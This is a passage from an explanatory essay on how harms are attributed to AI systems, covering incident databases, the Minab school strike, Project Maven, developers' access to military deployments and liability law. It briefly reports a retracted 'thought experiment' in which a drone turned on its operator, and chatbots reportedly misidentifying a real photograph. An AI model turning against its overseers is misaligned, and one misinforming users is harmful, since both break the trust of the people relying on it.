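There had been no simulation either. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice saying Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run such a test. Such corrections often change only part of an article. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* has a new headline, but its opening sentence still refers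 to "a simulated test".

The reporters' mistake was partly understandable, because the officer in charge of such tests had described one. The reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya, by contrast, concerned a real weapon and a real battle.

### Claude's remorse

The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* (2026) discusses what Claude reportedly told the journalist Shane Harris about the US military using it to select targets. Harris told an audience in Amsterdam that when he asked Claude how it felt about that use, it called this "genuinely troubling" and mentioned the deaths of "more than 170 children at a school in Tehran". The school was in Minab, a 16-hour drive from Tehran, and many of the dead were adults.

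The answer would be no better as evidence even if Claude had got every fact right. A language model composes its reply from what it learned in training, the conversation so far and any documents it can search. The copy of Claude that answers a journalist has no access to what another copy produced inside Maven on a classified network. It may repeat press reports about that copy, but the evidence is then the press reports.

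Harris also phrased the question as though Claude had been involved. Suppose that a chatbot asked in this way expresses regret 80% of the time, whether or not the military used it for a strike. Its regret would then not change the probability that it was involved, and neither would a denial.

The New Republic corrected the facts but accepted the confession, referring to Claude and "the missiles it directs". Reporters had other evidence that Claude was used in Maven during the campaign, but none that it chose the school. Claude's later remarks about the strike aren't evidence that it did, just as Grok's "apology" for its images proved nothing about them.

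### How two databases admit a case

Researchers and officials often consult incident databases to find out how frequently AI causes harm. As of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Two large public collections also work very differently.

Human editors at the AI Incident Database gather reports about the same event into one record. The database held more than 750 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules and defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". "Alleged" means that a public source has made the claim. The editors do not decide whether it is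 true.

To decide whether an AI system was "implicated" in a harm, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, which is a loose form of the but-for test. In principle, this excludes cases where AI contributed to a harm that would have happened anyway, but editors can only apply the test to what their sources claim.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on language models to run its monitor, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Models sort events from a news feed into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. They also label each article about an event, and the monitor uses the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the articles, so its incidents are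 allegations, even though its definition of an incident doesn't include the word "alleged".

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits a case | Human editors | Language models |
| Link between AI and harm | Harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it | AI "directly or indirectly" led to harm, or plausibly could |
| How doubt appears | Words such as "allegedly" in the title | No set wording |
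| Later articles on the same event | Editors add them to the existing record | After four days, they are likely to become a separate event |
| Later reports that undermine the claim | Editors revise, reclassify or remove the record | The method sets out no step for this |

Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, editors would normally exclude Hamilton's drone as a thought experiment, PromptLock as a proof of concept that harmed nobody, and the 80% figure as a total that they can't break down into specific events.

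The OECD monitor's entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), correctly labels it a hazard, but by a narrow margin. The models that classify the articles marked two of the five under this entry as incidents with real harm. Two more articles like those would have changed the label to "incident" by four votes to three, without any change in the prototype.

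### One entry traced back

The monitor has at least four entries for the strike on the school in Minab, so anyone who counted entries would count one harmful event at least four times. In March, OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) named Maven and gave a toll of over 175. In April, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) named Maven again. In June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) named Claude and gave a toll of around 120 children. The monitor classed the June entry as an incident "despite uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude.

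OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 18 March, is the most confident of the four. Its summary states that an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused a targeting error that killed 165 to 180 civilians. The word "reportedly" qualifies only the identity of the system, not the claim that AI caused the error.

Yet the entry is labelled a "hazard", with the explanation that no direct harm has occurred. That explanation is word for word the one given for an article about Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon. The entry lists six Italian articles, most of them about that dispute or AI companies' policies. The models marked three of the articles as hazards, two as background and only one as an incident, so the entry received the most common label, "hazard".

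Of the six pieces, the one marked as an incident is by D. Belli and P. Nemitz on the site TPI, and its title refers to the red lines of AI that people should not cross. It is the only one that the monitor describes as attributing a fatal error to Claude. The attribution therefore comes from an opinion article, not from an investigator, a witness or a document. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

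The other database handled the same strike more carefully. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* uses "purportedly" and "reportedly" in its title, and its description places Maven and Claude in the campaign's targeting work, not in this strike. One of its two attached reports is the Guardian essay arguing that people had wrongly blamed AI. But an automatic classification on the same page lists "AI" as the main cause, without the title's qualifiers. MIT also runs a language model over the database's reports to score severity and list possible causes, so someone who downloads only such labels may not learn that AI's role was only alleged.

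In a linked record, Gemini and Grok reportedly told users that an authentic photograph of the strike victims' graveyard came from an unrelated disaster.

### Involvement that stays hidden

Both databases depend on published reports, so neither can include cases where the software's role is secret. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or sector has had no incidents. A database can also include false cases while missing real ones. Suppose software contributed to 100 harmful strikes, and reporters found out about ten of them but wrongly blamed software for five strikes it had no part in. The database would hold 15 records, a third of them wrong, and would miss 90 real cases.

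Sometimes nobody asks whether an AI system was involved. Airwars and its partner took about two years to connect an American official's remarks about Maven to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death, and at Barisha the delay was more than six years. Military reviewers could have asked much earlier, but none of the reviews that Airwars has read examined the technology.

In other cases, officials leave the software out of the record, as police do when they write that they found a suspect "through investigative means," or they withhold the record, as the Pentagon has done with its report on Minab. Such omissions are harder to correct than a false accusation. The New York researchers could come forward within days because ESET had made its claim in public. A man whose police file doesn't mention a facial recognition search may never learn that there was one to dispute.

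### Who benefits

Commanders benefit when the public blames a machine, because the error then sounds like a technical accident and draws attention away from the people who approved the attack. After Minab, the early argument about Claude distracted from an outdated military database, according to excerpts in Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*. But there is no sign that commanders started the rumour about Claude. Outside commentators spread it, and the officials who first leaked findings blamed human error.

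Suppliers benefit when their software's role goes unnoticed, since they avoid lawsuits and keep their contracts. A military that wants to keep using the software has a similar interest. But both also want credit when it works. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior official "boasted" about AI's help with the 2024 strikes, while Central Command later said it "did not know". Investigators should save such boasts, because they make a later denial harder to sustain.

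Security companies gain from alarming news about attackers. ESET sells protection against ransomware, and Safe Security employed half of the withdrawn paper's authors. This motive is a reason to check their claims, but it does not prove them false. ESET's description of the code, for example, was accurate.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

Editors covering PromptLock needed to ask which organisation had lost its files. A sample on VirusTotal may come from a criminal, a victim or a researcher, so its presence there doesn't show that an attack took place.

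Anyone citing the 80% figure could have asked its authors to pick one of the 2,272 attacks and explain what AI did in it. A reporter writing about the drone could have asked the Air Force for the date and place of the test before publishing.

An interviewer can test a chatbot's confession that it chose the target of a strike by inventing another strike and asking how it feels about having chosen that target. If the reply also expresses regret, the regret about the real strike is worthless as evidence. Even if the chatbot replies that the invented strike never happened, its confession isn't based on the log of the real strike, because it has no access to that log.

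Before citing a database entry, a researcher should find the earliest article listed under it that makes the claim and check whether that article relies on a document, a witness or only on another article. Before counting entries, the researcher should merge those that describe the same event.

To find hidden AI involvement, reviewers need to check for it even when no one suspects it. After every harmful strike or mistaken arrest, they could record which programs had shown the target or suspect to the people who made the decision, and what those programs had displayed. If they find none, they should list the records they searched.

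## Holding the developer responsible

A full record of which programs officers consulted before a strike could establish that a system contributed to the deaths, but not that its developer owes the victims anything. To establish that, someone has to identify what the developer did wrong, such as selling a model it knew was faulty, and find a rule that makes the developer liable for it.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

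The best-known rule is Principle 13 of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Guiding Principles aren't legally binding, but many governments and large companies accept them as a standard. Principle 13 covers three relations between a company and a harm. A company causes a harm if its activities bring it about. It contributes if its activities help or encourage someone else to bring it about. It is directly linked if someone else does the harm with the company's product or service and the company did nothing to help or encourage it.

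In the Principles, "contribute" describes a company's conduct, not a system's output. A model's summary can help to bring about a strike, but the company that made the model probably hasn't contributed in this sense if it tested the model properly and warned the buyer about its limits.

In a hypothetical strike, an air force bombs a bakery and kills nine people. An armed group had stored fuel there until two years earlier. A language model summarised 60 pages of reports on the site and left out the one line recording that the group had gone. The targeting platform displayed the summary and kept the original reports two clicks away. Both programs ran on a cloud company's servers. The air force caused the deaths, and the responsibility of the model developer, the platform developer and the cloud company depends on what each did.

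| Company | What it did | Relation to the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Knew from tests that the model dropped such lines in one summary out of 20, and didn't tell the buyer | Contributing |
| Platform integrator | Designed the screen to speed up approvals, although trial users had stopped opening the reports | Contributing |
| Cloud host | Rented out the same servers it rents to everyone | Directly linked |

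If the model maker had disclosed the fault and the air force had used the model anyway, the maker would be closer to having only a direct link to the harm. This matters to the bereaved because, under Principle 22, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help to remedy it, for example by paying compensation. A company with only a direct link need not compensate anyone, but it should use its influence over the customer and consider ending the relationship.

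A company's position can also change over time. John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles, described contribution and direct linkage as points on a continuum. He thought a company's place on it depended on how far it had enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and how good its preventive steps were. If reporters documented three more strikes like the one on the bakery, and the cloud host then renewed its contract without asking about them, it would be hard to describe the host as merely linked to a fifth strike.

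### What developers can see

Two of Ruggie's three factors depend on what the company could know. The most detailed evidence about this comes from a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The company had refused to give up contractual bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In a declaration quoted by AI News (2026), the Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy wrote that staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable Claude, and cannot read what military users enter. Updates need the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

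In April, Anthropic repeated to an appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) explains that the government was treating Anthropic as a possible saboteur, and that Anthropic used the 96-page filing to argue that it couldn't sabotage a system it couldn't reach. Anthropic therefore had a reason to understate its access, but a false declaration to a court would have been a serious risk, and the Pentagon could easily have exposed it.

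On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one, although a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation in August. The government's concern was that Anthropic could use its influence over its models to interfere with military operations. That concern could be justified even if Ramasamy is right, because a developer can influence a model through training without seeing what users ask.

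In June, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the school in Minab. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He also said he thought the company's principle, that a human makes the final decision, "was obeyed here". The Next Web points out that he can't know this if he doesn't know how the models were used. Amodei may have been repeating a customer's assurance, since Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war, had said publicly that humans would always make the final decisions.

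OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting its limits. It published this after agreeing to supply classified networks. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself, including classifiers that scan for forbidden uses. The models stay in the cloud, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task the model had refused.

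These measures could well catch an officer who asks a model to run a swarm of drones, but they are much less likely to reveal a model's role in an ordinary strike. Suppose an officer pastes in 40 locations, asks the model to sort them by distance from a port, and sends the first five to a colleague who plans attacks. A classifier would receive only a request to sort a list. OpenAI's post doesn't mention keeping logs or giving investigators access to them.

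*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on contract papers obtained by The Intercept. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, lets the company's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars. It also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out completely. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the difference may mean nothing.

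CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Palantir as the system's main integrator, which places it closer to the user than a model maker. In a BBC interview reported by MyJoyOnline, Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for the UK and Europe, said that responsibility for how people use the output must always remain "with the military organisation". His view concerns blame and doesn't establish how much of a strike Palantir's own staff can see.

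A developer that cannot see an individual strike may still know much about the risk. For example, it can measure how often its model misreads an old document. The 2025 contracts committed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to "risk forecasting" exercises for the Pentagon, which suggests that both sides expected the companies to foresee problems. The words "should have known" are therefore important, because if only actual knowledge counted, a company that kept no logs would be harder to hold responsible than a careful competitor that kept them.

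Asking the customer can also antagonize it. According to Fortune (2026), a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, alleged that Palantir had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had asked whether its models played a part in the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. Whichever account is right, an official presented such a question as a grievance, and a supplier that expects this reaction will probably ask less. Microsoft's knowledge of how its military customer used its products was also limited, because its reviewers never opened the customer's files.

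### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic has only the first two. Neither list forbids a model from recommending a building to an officer who then approves the attack. If Bloomberg's sources are right about Minab, Maven did that, and an identical strike using either company's model would cross neither company's red lines. The model could therefore have contributed to the deaths even if Amodei is correct that nobody broke the policy.

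The limits in OpenAI's contract are narrower than the slogans suggest. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't always require a person to approve each target. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only deployment to close this gap, since a drone without a connection can't use a model in a data centre.

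The two sides have also argued over model refusals, which are another limit on use. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted this wording at some point, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that removed a safeguard at a customer's request would find it harder to claim that it was only directly linked to the resulting harm and didn't contribute to it.

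### Should only the state answer?

There is a serious case against holding suppliers responsible. The law of war places the duty to verify a target on the attacker, who has the intelligence and chooses whether to fire. A company that could block an operation would have a power over war that nobody elected it to hold. The companies disclaim that power. Anthropic's head of policy has told the court that it wants no veto over tactical decisions, and Altman told employees that OpenAI doesn't "get to make operational decisions", according to Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of these companies, also objects to private firms making determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

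All of this supports the view that the state must answer for the attack, but the supplier may also have something to answer for. The military did not train the model and may not know how it fails. Janes understands from conversations with Palantir that the company's software can automate the process so that once an operator approves a target, the system connects the firing circuit to the weapon. The army decides whether to turn this feature on, but Palantir builds it, decides what the operator sees before approving a target, and knows how it performed in trials.

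Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of being "quick to shift blame to the military". Others blamed the people who had fed Maven its data, in what Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* calls a "blame game". A harm can have several causes, so blaming one party does not by itself clear another. The jury in the Tesla case, for example, found both the driver and the manufacturer at fault. Under the Guiding Principles, too, a company is responsible whether or not the state meets its own duties.

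Criminal law requires the accuser to prove much more. Dutch courts convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government an ingredient of mustard gas, because they found that he knew what it was for. A company that sells a general-purpose model and can't read the prompts knows far less about what its customers are doing.

### European and Californian law

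The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover any of the harms described so far. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and its rules on evidence address the outsider's main problem. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. In cases of great technical complexity, it can presume defectiveness or causation once the claimant shows that the one in question is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

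If the Benavides crash happened in Spain in 2028 with a newly marketed car, and Tesla had the crash data but didn't produce it, the court would presume the car was defective unless Tesla proved otherwise. The family would not need a hacker to recover the data. Under Article 13 of the directive, Tesla also couldn't pay the victims less because a third party, such as the driver, was partly at fault. On the Florida jury's figures, it would owe them the full $129 million in compensation and would have to recover the driver's share from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the actual award.

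The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. That would include a death like Adam Raine's, though a developer would probably argue that a chatbot's words are information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. The directive doesn't cover loss of liberty, so a man in Robert Williams's position could claim only if his 30 hours in custody had left him with a diagnosed condition or other listed damage.

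The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, would be more useful to him. Article 26(10) requires police who use face matching on recorded images to document each use in the case file, which American officers often fail to do. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or ten if someone has died.

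The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police face matching, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report incidents depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it is presumably delayed too. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A victim may never see these reports.

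Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Product Liability Directive has no such exclusion, but a claim over a military strike abroad would face disputes about which country's law applies and whether the product had been marketed in the EU. Classified evidence would be another obstacle.

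California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. For harm that has already happened, the definition mostly covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only when the model contributed in certain ways, such as helping with a biological weapon or acting without meaningful human oversight. A wrongful arrest or one teenager's death doesn't qualify. The Minab strike had enough victims, but people approved it, and the law excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A lawyer could use the UN mission's finding of a war crime to dispute that the strike was lawful, but not that people approved it.

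### Suing a military supplier in the United States

American courts have already heard a case similar to the Minab case. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built the ship's computerised air-defence system, Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. It reasoned that in combat the military owes no duty of reasonable care to those it directs force against, and that letting victims sue the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly. The protection is weakest where a contractor did something the military had not authorised. That was the issue in *Hencely v. Fluor*, a wounded soldier's suit that reached the Supreme Court.

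The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter because he could not open the escape hatch. A manufacturer is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The defence fits language models badly, because nobody writes precise specifications for what a model will put in a summary. The duty to warn also makes the developer's test results important. In the bakery case, the model maker would lose the defence because it did not disclose the model's error rate.

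A claimant who got past both might still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if its release would endanger national security. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had arranged the CIA flights that took them to be tortured. The court dismissed the suit by six votes to five because it thought a trial would risk exposing secrets even if the men could make their case from public evidence.

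| Rule | Would it help in a civilian case? | Would it help in a military case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, for death or injury; not for detention alone | Rarely |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for police files and logs, once the rules apply | No, excluded |
| California's SB 53 | Only in a catastrophe | Almost never |
| Ordinary US lawsuit | Yes, as in Benavides | Rarely, because of the three barriers |
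| UN Guiding Principles | Yes, but no court enforces them | Yes, with the same weakness |

The law is therefore weakest where outsiders have the least evidence. A claimant with no evidence loses under any rule, so for military systems, better records would probably help claimants more than a new right to sue.

### Records for each strike

The US military already labels some of its AI output. Airwars reported, from remarks by the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that by 2025 the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The agency supplies satellite intelligence and took over much of Maven. The label's usefulness depends on whether it stays attached when an analyst copies a detection into a target file, and whether anyone can search for it a year later. Central Command's statement that it had "no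 way of knowing" about al-Qaim concerned a strike in early 2024, possibly before the label existed.

A useful record of a strike would show whether the AI system found the target, ranked it, summarised its file or matched it with a bomb. It would also include the software version, the age of the data, the output as the officer saw it, and any warning that somebody overrode. Recording only whether AI was used would achieve little, because the answer would almost always be yes. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

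The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping a record of each strike. At 20 megabytes each, records of the campaign's 13,500 strikes would take up 270 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. At ten minutes each, completing them would take staff 2,250 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Keeping old versions of the models and the imagery they used would cost far more, as would changing contracts. The Brennan Center doubts that even the Pentagon can always get the data it needs to monitor companies' proprietary systems, so the right to the logs has to be in the contract before anyone needs them.

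Security is a better objection. Foreign spies would badly want a collection of these records because it would reveal what American sensors can see and which disguises fool the software. Officers who fear the record might also deliberate elsewhere and enter only the result. But the military already keeps equally sensitive target files, and creating a classified record doesn't oblige anyone to publish it.

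### Access and publication after grave harm

Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review, and a public explanation of the system's role. He notes that the Red Cross has recommended reviews after operations, and re-testing or suspending AI systems when concerns emerge about their reliability or legality.

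The suspension is the hardest part to defend. If Maven supports nearly every strike, suspending it could halt much of a campaign, which would give an enemy a reason to fabricate or exaggerate harm. Planners might also rush the same work by hand, using the same outdated database. A narrower rule would suspend only the function in doubt, such as recommendations for sites whose records nobody had checked in the past two years. If the published accounts are correct, that rule would have removed the Minab school from Maven's list of recommendations.

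Independent review has fewer drawbacks, because the reviewers can hold security clearances. The Pentagon's inspector general already investigates the department from inside, though the secretary of defense can block inquiries that touch on sensitive operations and must then tell Congress. Reviewers also need the evidence to be preserved. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude on its classified networks. No examiner can re-run Claude's part in the Iran campaign unless somebody saved the version running in February, along with its settings and logs.

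Since 2018, US law has required the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, and one of these reports eventually acknowledged a death in al-Qaim. Congress could require the report to also state which AI functions informed each acknowledged strike. An enemy would learn very little from an entry published a year or more later. However, the report would cover only the deaths that the military acknowledges, so it would not have helped the men in the van at Barisha.

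### What Congress did in 2026

Members of Congress mostly wrote letters. After Minab, Senate Democrats asked the defense secretary whether anyone had used AI to select the target, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The senators who demanded the inquiry's findings in July also asked for a plan to prevent a repetition, Stewart and Ali reported. The Pentagon replied only that the investigation was continuing.

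The main legislative proposal is in the defence policy bill for 2027. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported that a House subcommittee released a draft in May directing the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and AI. The text Hudson describes would extend AI policy to systems that support or "materially influence" target development and recommendations to attack. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* took this to mean that the Pentagon would need "some kind of governance" for the decision-support tools it had used against Iran. The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. The full House, the Senate and the president still had to act on it.

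This would close a gap, because Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and Maven is not a weapon. But a governance policy might not require a log for each strike, and Hudson's account of the bill mentions no requirement that the Pentagon publish one. Another amendment, listed by the House Armed Services Committee, would require the release of an inspector general's evaluation of targeting in Latin America and the Caribbean. Congress could do the same for Minab.

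Some of the requests would have changed little at Minab. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the American advocacy group ARI urged Congress to guarantee that service members keep the final decision over lethal autonomous weapons, but by every published account, people already had it at Minab. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Congress appears to have passed no law by early December requiring the Pentagon to disclose AI's role in a strike that killed civilians.
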